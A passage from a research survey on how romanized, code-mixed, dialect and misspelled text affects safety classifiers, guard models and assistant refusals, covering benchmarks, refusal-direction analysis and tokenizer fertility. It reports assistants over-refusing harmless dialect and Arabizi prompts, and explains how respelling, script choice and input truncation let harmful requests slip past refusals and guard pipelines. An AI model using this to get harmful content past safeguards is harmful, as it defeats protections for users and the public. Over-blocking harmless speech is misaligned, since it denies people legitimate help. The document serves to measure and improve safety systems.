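A guard model that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot first rewrite a message in standard spelling, and neither can an encoder, so both depend entirely on recovering the intended words implicitly. An assistant in reasoning mode can do both, which is another reason it may understand a message that its classifier misread.

### Why a model can understand a request without refusing it

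The math problems measure comprehension and contain nothing to refuse. Most accounts of why an assistant might understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it start from a difference between pretraining and safety training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, including typos, slang and romanized languages. Because "stoopid" appears in the same kinds of sentence as "stupid", the model learns that the two mean much the same. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, mostly in standard spelling. The model learns to refuse when its internal state resembles the states those examples produced. A respelled request may produce a state close enough for the model to recover the meaning but not close enough to trigger a refusal.

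The first half of this explanation has good support. In a test on derogatory speech, *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found that the open model gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of items in romanized Bangla but only 79% in Bangla script, and attributes the difference to the amount of Latin-script text on the web. So a model may understand a nonstandard spelling better than the standard one. The second half is harder to check because companies rarely publish their safety training data. A direct test would be to add respelled requests to the safety training and measure whether refusals recover while comprehension stays the same.

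A simpler explanation is that safety training teaches a model to react to alarming words, and respelling hides those words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that harmful requests without such words still drew refusals 100% of the time, while harmless requests that contained them drew refusals 59% of the time. Refusal evidently depends on more than the presence of alarming words. But every word in those harmful requests was still easy to recognize, unlike a misspelled word.

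A model can also appear safe because it did not understand the message. In the Bangla study, some models recognized a derogatory word perfectly in romanized form but not at all once it had spaces in it. They then did not use the word, but only because they had not recognized it, so a tester who counts only harmful replies would record an improvement. The tester therefore also has to check comprehension, for example by asking the model to restate the message in standard spelling.

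### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for the gap inside the model. At every layer and token position, a model represents the text as a list of numbers, its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a way to find the part of the activations connected with refusal. The researcher runs the model on many harmful requests and averages the activations at layer *l* and position *i*, which gives *μ*. The same procedure with harmless requests gives *ν*. The difference between the two averages is a candidate for the refusal direction:

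*r*ᵢ,ₗ = *μ*ᵢ,ₗ − *ν*ᵢ,ₗ

Averaging removes most of the differences between individual requests, such as topic and length, and keeps what separates the two groups. The positions come just after the user's text, where the chat format marks the end of the message. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. *COSMIC* (2025) uses the last five such positions, so a model with 32 layers has 5 × 32 = 160 candidates, from which the researcher selects one.

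*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies this method to 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, using activations from only the last position. It divides the difference by its length to get a direction, *r̂*, of length 1. To place a request on this direction, one multiplies its activations *x* by *r̂*, number by number, and adds the products.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r̂* = (0.8, −0.6).

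| Text | Activations | Position along *r̂* |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (5, 1) | 3.4 |
| A harmful request in standard spelling | (4, 1) | 2.6 |
| The same request respelled | (2, 2) | 0.4 |
| Average harmless request | (1, 4) | −1.6 |

The midpoint between the two averages is 0.9. In this invented case, respelling the request moves it from the harmful side of the midpoint to the harmless side, and the model becomes less likely to refuse. The model could still have recovered the meaning, because its activations contain information that this direction does not measure.

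The evidence on whether real respellings do this is mostly indirect. The 900 requests in the 2026 example come from two collections in standard English, so they show how the model separates clean text but not where a respelled request would fall. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that languages covered by safety training share one refusal direction. If that is right, a respelled request only has to land far enough along that shared direction to be refused. The restriction to languages covered by safety training fits the explanation above, since informal and romanized spellings may well fall outside that coverage.

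Zhuo and colleagues found that the activations for clean text and for the same text with invisible characters became less similar as the text grew longer. This drift could easily change a request's position along the refusal direction, but they measured overall similarity, which does not show which way the activations moved. Timing may also matter, because a model that recovers a fragmented word late has fewer layers left in which to connect it with harm. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that Gemma models rebuild such words in early layers, while Qwen and Llama do so more gradually.

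Behavioral tests have given mixed results. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, found that phonetic respelling weakened the safety signal inside models that still understood the requests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that fixed disguises, such as encodings and set framings, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against its Fable 5. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different models and different kinds of change. Developers can add well-known disguises to safety training one by one, but informal spelling has no fixed list of forms. Low success rates for disguises are therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a message from somebody who normally writes with informal spelling.

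### Checking the reply

An output classifier can avoid much of the spelling problem, because assistants usually write in standard spelling even when the user doesn't. If somebody asks for "sum funy prank kall ideas", the reply will most likely begin with "Here are some ideas for a prank call" or similar. Zheng and colleagues found that models also kept writing normally tokenized text when their input was tokenized abnormally. The classifier therefore receives the kind of text it was trained on.

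This stops working when the reply takes on the user's way of writing. A user who writes in romanized Hindi will often get an answer in romanized Hindi, which is what most such users want. Someone may also ask for a reply in the style of a teenager's text messages, or for the next part of a story in dialect. A reply's script can also change unprompted. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on converting Bangla dialects into standard Bangla, and 69.5% of its output drifted out of the expected script until the prompt included examples. An output classifier for multilingual users therefore needs testing on nonstandard replies as well as nonstandard requests. Evaluations often cover only the requests, as in *BanglaShield* (2026), which gave the guard models only the user's prompt.

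When a model answers a respelled request in standard spelling, the classifier avoids the spelling problem, but the reply can still be hard to judge. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guard models on WildGuardTest, an English benchmark with labels for both messages and replies. Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 73.0 on the messages and 66.4 on the replies. PolyGuard reached 88.1 and 77.9, and the other guard models in the comparison also did worse on replies. The size of the gap is uncertain because F1 depends partly on the share of harmful texts, which can differ between the two sets. Replies are plausibly harder to classify because they are longer and can be harmful in one paragraph and cautious in the next.

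### Scoring a reply as it streams

Chat services usually show a reply while the assistant is still writing it. A classifier that needs the complete text must either delay the reply or give its verdict after the user has read most of it. Streaming classifiers avoid this by scoring the text so far after every token *j*. The streaming Qwen3Guard, as *SalamahBench* (2026) describes it, gives a safety label and a harm category each time. In the usual evaluation rule, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) also applies, a reply counts as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time:

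flag the reply if *s*(*t*₁, …, *t*ⱼ) ≥ *τ* for at least one *j*

The rule gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 at each token and the errors are independent. Over a 500-token reply, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Errors at neighboring tokens are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a long harmless reply is still more likely to trigger a false alarm than a short one. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) evaluates its own streaming classifier with a "debounced" rule, which generally means one that ignores brief, isolated signals.

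Streaming classifiers are somewhat less accurate because they must classify a reply before it is complete. *Predict, Don't React* reports an average F1 of 81.0 for the 4-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard in strict mode across six English benchmarks of replies. The generative version of the same size, which reads complete replies, averages 83.6 on the same benchmarks in the Qwen Team's results. The difference ranges from 0.6 points on BeaverTails to 4.2 on XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless questions that sound dangerous.

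These benchmarks use standard spelling. Respelled words can also delay a streaming classifier's reaction. If the tokenizer splits a word into four pieces, the first three scores come before the word is complete, and the classifier may not react until the last piece or later. A delay of a few tokens is usually harmless, but in a romanized reply where nearly every word is split, more of the text could reach the user before the score rises.

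### Reading request and reply together

Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the request and reply together. This lets it judge a reply such as "Yes, the second one, and leave it overnight", which on its own could be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's current system, reports that judging replies in their full conversational context fixed weaknesses in an earlier system that examined outputs alone.

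The first check in Anthropic's system is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the assistant's activations as input. It multiplies them by weights and adds up the results, much like the calculation for the refusal direction, except that it learns the weights from labeled examples. The assistant computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

A summary by UNU, the United Nations University, gives the details. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges on to the exchange classifier, and the final score gives the probe slightly more weight:

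final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 0.9 and the exchange classifier gives only 0.3 because of odd spelling, the combined score is 0.63, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still block the exchange. The exchange classifier can't always compensate for the probe in the same way. It never receives the 94.5% of exchanges that the first stage doesn't pass on, so nothing later in the system can correct what the probe misses there.

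*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the full system needs one-fortieth of the computation of an exchange classifier applied to all traffic. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the compute for running the assistant. UNU compares its false-positive rate of 0.05% on real traffic with 0.38% for the previous generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testers' attempts to defeat the system, no single method obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These results are strong, but they combine all kinds of traffic and attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of spelling.

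The probe has an advantage on respelled requests because it works on the assistant's activations. It has no tokenizer of its own that could split the message differently, and if the assistant has recovered a word, the probe can use the recovered form. But it may also share the assistant's weaknesses, since a respelling that moves a request along the refusal direction could lower the probe's score for the same reason.

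If the reply is explicit, its standard wording can make up for a request the exchange classifier can't read. But the classifier still has to interpret the respelled message when the reply is short and relies on the request for its meaning, as in the overnight example.

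## Romanized, code-mixed and dialect spelling

Bangla has about 250 million speakers, who write it online in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Classifiers miss harmful messages and block harmless ones in this everyday writing, even when the writers aren't trying to disguise anything.

### One Bangla request in three written forms

*BanglaShield*, a benchmark from October 2026, includes every prompt in Bangla script, romanized and code-mixed forms, with the same label for all three. Its test set has 2,049 prompts, of which 698 are Safe and 1,351 are Offensive (insulting, but not a request for harmful help), Harmful or Severe. A translation model produced the romanized versions. For the code-mixed versions, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu translations and left the rest in Bangla script.

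Six language models assigned each prompt one of the four labels, and three guard models classified each prompt as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts each system passed as safe and the percentage of safe prompts it flagged.

| System | Unsafe passed, Bangla script | Unsafe passed, code-mixed | Unsafe passed, romanized | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, romanized |
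|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| *Average of the six* | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
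| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

Romanization roughly doubled the false-negative rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, the two guards that did best in Bangla script. Among Severe prompts, the most dangerous category, PolyGuard caught 83.8% in Bangla script but only 55.5% when the same prompts were written in Latin letters. Code-mixing reduced detection much less, perhaps because most of the words stayed in Bangla script. The benchmark has no code-mixed text written entirely in Latin letters, although many people who mix Bangla and English write that way.

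Llama Guard 3 is the only system that caught more unsafe prompts after romanization, about 74 more by the rates in the table. But it also flagged about 131 more safe prompts, and its overall accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.1%. The whole gain came from milder prompts, because the share of Severe prompts it caught went from 63.5% to 63.1%. This pattern suggests that the classifier flags unfamiliar text more readily without interpreting its meaning any more accurately.

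The absolute numbers warrant some caution. Nobody checked the romanized and code-mixed prompts by hand. Romanized Bangla has no standard spelling, so real messages probably vary more than the output of one translation model. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer complaints made by putting product reviews into templates. In one example, a buyer asks how to get help from a seller about poor durability. These complaints look nothing like harmful requests, so the low false-positive rates are weak evidence of how classifiers handle harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

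The labels come from rules applied to whole categories of older datasets. For example, all mental-health prompts from one source are labeled Harmful, regardless of content. This may inflate the false-negative rates, but it can't explain why the rates rise with romanization, because each prompt has the same label in all three forms. Most of the six language models are small or older, and stronger models may well do better.

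Romanization mattered least for the 108 locally written prompts drawn from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The language models chose the correct label out of four for only 9.0% of these prompts in Bangla script and 6.8% in romanized form. Respelling can hide only harm that a model would otherwise have recognized, and the models seldom judged these prompts correctly in any form.

### Why some models complied less

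The six language models also answered the 1,351 unsafe prompts, and other language models judged the replies. An appropriate reply to a Harmful or Severe prompt was a refusal, a safe redirection or information that only reduces harm, while an appropriate reply to an Offensive prompt was a useful answer. On average, 78.3% of replies were appropriate for prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% for code-mixed prompts and 68.0% for romanized prompts. For example, GPT-4.1 mini refused to write a misleading script about a political candidate when asked in Bangla script, but wrote one when the request was romanized.

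Yet average compliance with Harmful and Severe requests fell slightly, from 35.8% in Bangla script to 34.0% in romanized form, though this average combines two opposite trends.

| Model | Complied with harmful request, Bangla script | Complied, romanized | Appropriate reply to Offensive prompt, Bangla script | Appropriate reply, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
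| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

The first four models complied more often with romanized requests, while Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model specialized in Bangla, complied much less often. *BanglaShield* concludes that these two probably failed to understand the text. Their share of appropriate replies to Severe prompts fell, from 83.2% to 71.9% for Command A+ and from 73.1% to 71.1% for TigerLLM, when greater caution should have raised it. Both also gave far fewer useful answers to Offensive prompts. Command A+ also showed little caution as a classifier, labeling 91.7% of all romanized prompts Safe. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns of a similar problem in African languages, where poorly written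 output can look like a refusal and make a model seem safer than it is.

The compliance figures are rough, because the two judge models agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether a reply complied, and a third model decided the rest. The first two agreed 81.9% of the time on whether a reply was appropriate.

The input classifier PolyGuard would have cut average compliance with harmful prompts from 35.8% to 19.6% in Bangla script, but only from 34.0% to 22.5% in romanized form. It would also have blocked 62.1% of the Offensive prompts in Bangla script, which the models should have answered. Asking each language model to classify the prompt before answering would have cut compliance by only about five percentage points in each form.

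### A benchmark with the opposite result

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve language models in twelve South Asian languages and found that attempts to override the models' instructions worked less often in romanized text than in native script. The average success rate was 75.5% in native script, 48.8% in mixed script and 41.6% in romanized text. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, most in Urdu (from 80.0% to 36.9%) and least in Tamil (from 67.9% to 44.8%). The effect varied more between models than between languages. The rate fell by 64 percentage points for Gemma 2 and 9 for GPT-4o, and hardly changed for two other models.

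IndicJR's definition of a successful attack explains much of the apparent conflict with *BanglaShield*. This part of IndicJR surrounds harmless tasks based on Wikipedia passages with instructions that press the model to ignore its rules. The model must reply in a fixed data format and declare whether it refuses, complies or abstains. The scoring counts a declaration of compliance as a success for the attacker and a badly formatted reply as an abstention. A model that can't read romanized Odia, or that gets the format wrong because of it, therefore looks more robust. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri didn't repeat the spelling comparison with free-form replies, and they note that their transliteration program may not romanize text the way people do.

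Their results are still evidence against a general rule that models comply more with romanized requests, as are the *BanglaShield* results for Command A+ and TigerLLM. In both cases, the lower compliance rate may reflect poor comprehension more than safety.

### Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters

Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, a romanization that uses digits for some Arabic sounds, as in "mar7aba" for "hello". *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) measured how often five assistants refused 210 harmful and 520 harmless Arabizi prompts. The table compares these results with the same assistants' refusal rates on a larger set of different prompts, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, so the comparison is only approximate.

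| Model | Harmful refused, standard Arabic | Harmless refused, standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi | Harmless refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% | 19.4% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 10.6% | 83.8% | 49.6% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% | 28.8% | 43.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.1% | 9.5% | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.9% | 8.3% | 30.0% | 8.3% |

Fanar and the two Qwen models let through most harmful requests written in Arabizi, while Llama and ALLaM refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Averaging the five models' results would hide both problems. Fanar, like ALLaM, was built for Arabic, so specializing in a language evidently doesn't guarantee safe behavior when people write it in another script.

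Zbib and colleagues then trained the models on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals in standard Arabic. Afterwards the models refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts in the mostly standard Arabic collection, but 34.8% to 88.6% of those in Arabizi. This fits the idea that safety training works best on the kind of spelling found in its training data, though the study didn't train a version on Arabizi for comparison.

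Spelling also makes these failures harder to measure. The study used Qwen3Guard to decide whether each reply was a refusal. It matched human labels 87.5% to 95.0% of the time on standard Arabic, two dialects and noisy text, but only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi. The human annotators agreed with each other on just 75% of the Arabizi cases. Some of the Arabizi prompts, which GPT-4o mini wrote, were also flawed. Annotators examined 30 of them and judged 22 natural or mostly natural, 6 understandable but unnatural, and 2 invalid or changed in meaning.

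Classifiers can do well on varieties that their training covers. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. They trained an encoder that was pretrained on about a billion tweets in Arabic dialects, and it reached an F1 of 95 or more in every variety except Moroccan, where it scored 85. They attribute the lower score partly to a shortage of Moroccan examples, but the dataset has fewer than half as many Algerian examples, and the encoder scored 95 on Algerian. The larger cause may be Moroccan vocabulary, which differs more from that of the other varieties. *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2026) reports 93.6% to 99.8% accuracy across six varieties for the winning entry in a competition on harmful Arabic prompts. Both classifiers had dialect text in their training data,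 and neither result covers Arabizi.

In a test by Sabadin and colleagues, guard models did worse on Hindi written in Latin letters than on almost any other language. The test used hateful statements without slurs or profanity and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English and 77.1% in romanized Hindi. It also flagged fewer harmless statements in romanized Hindi than in any of the other ten languages. PolyGuard flagged 60% of the hateful romanized Hindi statements and 57% of the harmless ones, which is little better than guessing. A keyword list in Devanagari, Hindi's own script, matched none of the romanized statements.

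A larger model didn't help with romanized Hindi. Across nine of the eleven languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard separated hateful from harmless statements much better than the 0.6-billion-parameter version. But in romanized Hindi, both ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one only 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. The test had no Devanagari version, so it can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language. The guards were also working outside their main task, which is to judge requests to an assistant.

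### Harmless dialect flagged as harmful

The best-documented cases of over-blocking concern African American English. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of annotated tweets and found the bias in all five. The labels were part of the problem. When Sap's group told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. A classifier trained on the original labels learns to repeat the annotators' misreadings.

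More recent models show similar biases. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many harmless messages an operator would block, because that depends on the threshold. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training. These models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for African American English texts than for standard English ones, and often scored the African American English texts lower. An assistant trained with such scores could learn to treat the dialect as a fault, before any safety classifier is involved.

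*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured false positives directly in filters that screen prompts for image generators. The tests used 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English, along with machine-made versions of each in five other varieties. The table shows results for NSFW-T, an open encoder, and for OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful missed | OpenAI: harmful missed |
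|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American and Chicano English as in standard English, but only half as many in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed slightly more harmful ones in dialect than in standard English. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian (24.1%) than in standard German (31.9%). The same dialect can therefore make one filter flag more harmless prompts and another miss more harmful ones, so an operator can't assume that a bias found in one filter will appear in another.

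Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters were reacting to unusual text in general. They added random typos to the standard prompts until an encoder placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point. One harmless prompt, about a boy on a skateboard, scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English. NSFW-T seems to associate particular features of the dialect with harm.

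The dialect prompts change vocabulary as well as spelling. The skateboard prompt, for example, contains the phrase "doing a sick jump trick and stuff" in its dialect version. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the bias comes from spellings such as "an'" and "da" alone. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them, so some may exaggerate the dialects.

The bias depended heavily on the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier of the same kind only on standard English, its false-positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the difference almost disappeared. The same translation process produced the dialect text for both training and testing, so naturally written dialect might require more examples.

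### LionGuard 2 and the value of local text

LionGuard 2, a classifier that Tan and colleagues built for the Singapore government, shows how much training on everyday local text can help. Most of its 26,207 training examples are comments from Singaporean online forums, many in Singlish. Three language models, chosen from six because they agreed best with six human annotators, labeled the examples. Government developers can use the classifier to check both messages and replies.

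Tan and colleagues compared it with commercial and open systems on RabakBench, a benchmark of Singaporean usage. The table gives F1 scores for the benchmark's Singlish and Tamil portions.

| System | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
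| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2 | 47.3 |

LionGuard 2's lead in Singlish probably comes partly from using the same list of harm categories as RabakBench, while the other systems follow their own policies. Its advantage is smaller or absent on general English. LionGuard 2 scored 73.7 on BeaverTails, against 76.4 for the AWS service, and 70.5 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, against 82.2 for Llama Guard 3.

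The training data mattered more than the size of the model. Models of the same design averaged an F1 of 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Combining the two raised the average only to 81.5. Tan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard 3 on the local data for 16 hours on a specialized processor, which raised its score on the Singlish portion of RabakBench from 55.2 to 89.8. Some of that gain must come from learning the benchmark's harm categories, not only its language.

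F1 fell when the team trained on local comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil, so they dropped the translations. A manual review led them to suspect that the translations had lost some of the originals' toxicity or misrepresented their context. The final training set contains Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where people mixed them into Singlish comments. LionGuard 2 still scored between 78 and 88 on the Chinese and Malay portions of RabakBench, apparently because its encoder represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages. This worked less well for Tamil, on which every encoder the team tried did poorly, and they plan to explore separate tokenization methods for it.

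## Tokenizer fertility across languages and its link to missed harm

LionGuard 2 performed poorly in Tamil, which led its developers to consider separate tokenization. More generally, tokenizers often split words into more pieces in the languages where classifiers and assistants do worst. Those languages usually also have the least training text, so heavy splitting could cause missed harm or could just be a sign of scarce data.

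### Measuring the disparity

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = tokens / words

The token premium compares the same text in two languages:

premium = tokens in the language / tokens in the English version

The two measures can give different results. Suppose an English sentence has 20 words and 24 tokens, a fertility of 1.2. Its Ukrainian translation has only 15 words, because Ukrainian has no articles, but 40 tokens, a fertility of 2.67. Fertility is 2.2 times as high in Ukrainian, but the premium is only 40 / 24 = 1.67. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) infers from fertilities of 2.7 and 1.2 that the same request costs more than twice as much in Ukrainian as in English. This inference assumes that both versions have the same number of words.

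Counting words by splitting at spaces doesn't work for Chinese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words. A whole Thai sentence may count as one word, so the resulting "fertility" mostly measures sentence length. For such languages, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports tokens per 100 characters instead. That measure isn't fully comparable across scripts either, since one Chinese character can carry as much meaning as a short English word. The premium avoids both problems because it counts the tokens in whole translated texts.

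Researchers summarize the inequality across many languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, gives this version:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*μ*)

Here *c*ᵢ is the average number of tokens that language *i* needs for a line of the parallel text, *n* is the number of languages and *μ* is the mean of the *c*ᵢ. Suppose three languages need 30, 40 and 80 tokens. The differences between them are 10, 50 and 40, and each appears twice in the double sum, which comes to 200. With a mean of 50, *G* = 200 / (2 × 9 × 50) = 0.22. If all three languages needed the same number of tokens, *G* would be 0. Doubling all three counts would leave *G* at 0.22, so a low value means that the languages need similar numbers of tokens, even if those numbers are all high.

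### Current figures

Petrov and colleagues drew wide attention to these gaps in 2023. As Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Token Tax*, they found that the tokenized length of the same text could differ more than 15-fold between languages. Gaps among European languages are now much smaller. Ovcharov ran six current tokenizers on parallel news text, with these results in tokens per word:

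| Language | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |
| Maltese | 3.10 | 2.61 | 3.39 |

The highest values for Ukrainian and Greek both come from Qwen3's tokenizer. The other five need at most about three tokens per Greek word.

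Outside Europe, the choice of tokenizer can matter even more. Regmi and colleagues measured 10.97 tokens per Nepali word for GPT-2, 6.98 for GPT-4, 6.57 for Qwen 2.5, 3.76 for Llama 3, 2.32 for GPT-4o and 1.58 for IndicBERTv2, an encoder for Indian languages. All six tokenizers use between 1.23 and 1.28 tokens per English word, so a developer who checks only English would see almost no difference between them.

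These figures come from edited text in standard spelling, so informal messages probably have higher fertility. Because fertility also differs between languages, a filter that treats few characters per token as a sign of disguise would flag ordinary Nepali when used with some tokenizers.

### Why some languages need more tokens

Because BPE merges the most frequent pairs, the languages with the most training text get most of the vocabulary. Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and Qwen3 splits it into nine, although Qwen3 has a larger vocabulary (151,000 entries versus 128,000). Ovcharov attributes the difference to how many Cyrillic entries each tokenizer has. Scarce data may also explain why Ukrainian needs 18% more tokens per word than Polish, whose grammar is about as complex.

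But data shares can't be the only cause. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports on about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Premiums still varied widely when the amount of data, its content and the vocabulary size were the same. The choice of vocabulary size for each language and the rules for splitting text before tokenization did affect them.

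Another cause is the way computers store characters. Many tokenizers start from bytes, and the UTF-8 standard uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Greek or Cyrillic letter, and three for a Thai or Devanagari character. A tokenizer may therefore use merges just to assemble a single Thai character. GPT-2's tokens cover an average of 1.66 bytes of Nepali, or little more than half a Devanagari character.

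While building a tokenizer for Nepali and English, Regmi and colleagues found that a pre-splitting rule inherited from GPT-2 can also raise fertility. Fertility in Nepali was about 4.4, and adding Nepali text to fix a suspected shortage made no difference. The rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. But Nepali, like many languages of South and Southeast Asia, writes most vowels as signs attached to consonants, and Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore cuts नेपाली ("Nepali") into six pieces, three consonants and three vowel signs. BPE can merge only within a piece, so the word needs at least six tokens however large the vocabulary is.

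This gives a lower limit on fertility, which anyone can calculate by counting the pieces the rule produces, without training a tokenizer. For Nepali the limit is 4.67 tokens per word, or 1.14 if the rule accepts marks as parts of words. Llama 3 gets below 4.67 because its variant of the rule lets a word begin with one character that isn't a letter, so a vowel sign can join the letters after it. To check the limit, the team trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule.

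| Language | Tokens per word, letters only | Tokens per word, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.48 | 2.11 |

The repair raised English fertility by about 2%, because whole words in the other language took up vocabulary entries that would otherwise have gone to English. Half of the training text was in the target language, far more than a general-purpose tokenizer would receive, so the gains in practice would be smaller. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed fertility by only 1.7% under the old rule but by 33.9% under the repaired one.

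GPT-4o's tokenizer accepts marks, but 63.3% of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face still use the old rule. This does no harm in a model that processes only English, because the rule makes no extra cuts in ordinary Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text.

### When the classifier runs out of tokens

High fertility can cause a classifier to miss harm that appears late in a long text. Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, and the software around them often discards the rest. The classifier then processes about the first 394 words at a fertility of 1.3 (512 / 1.3), but only the first 128 at a fertility of 4.

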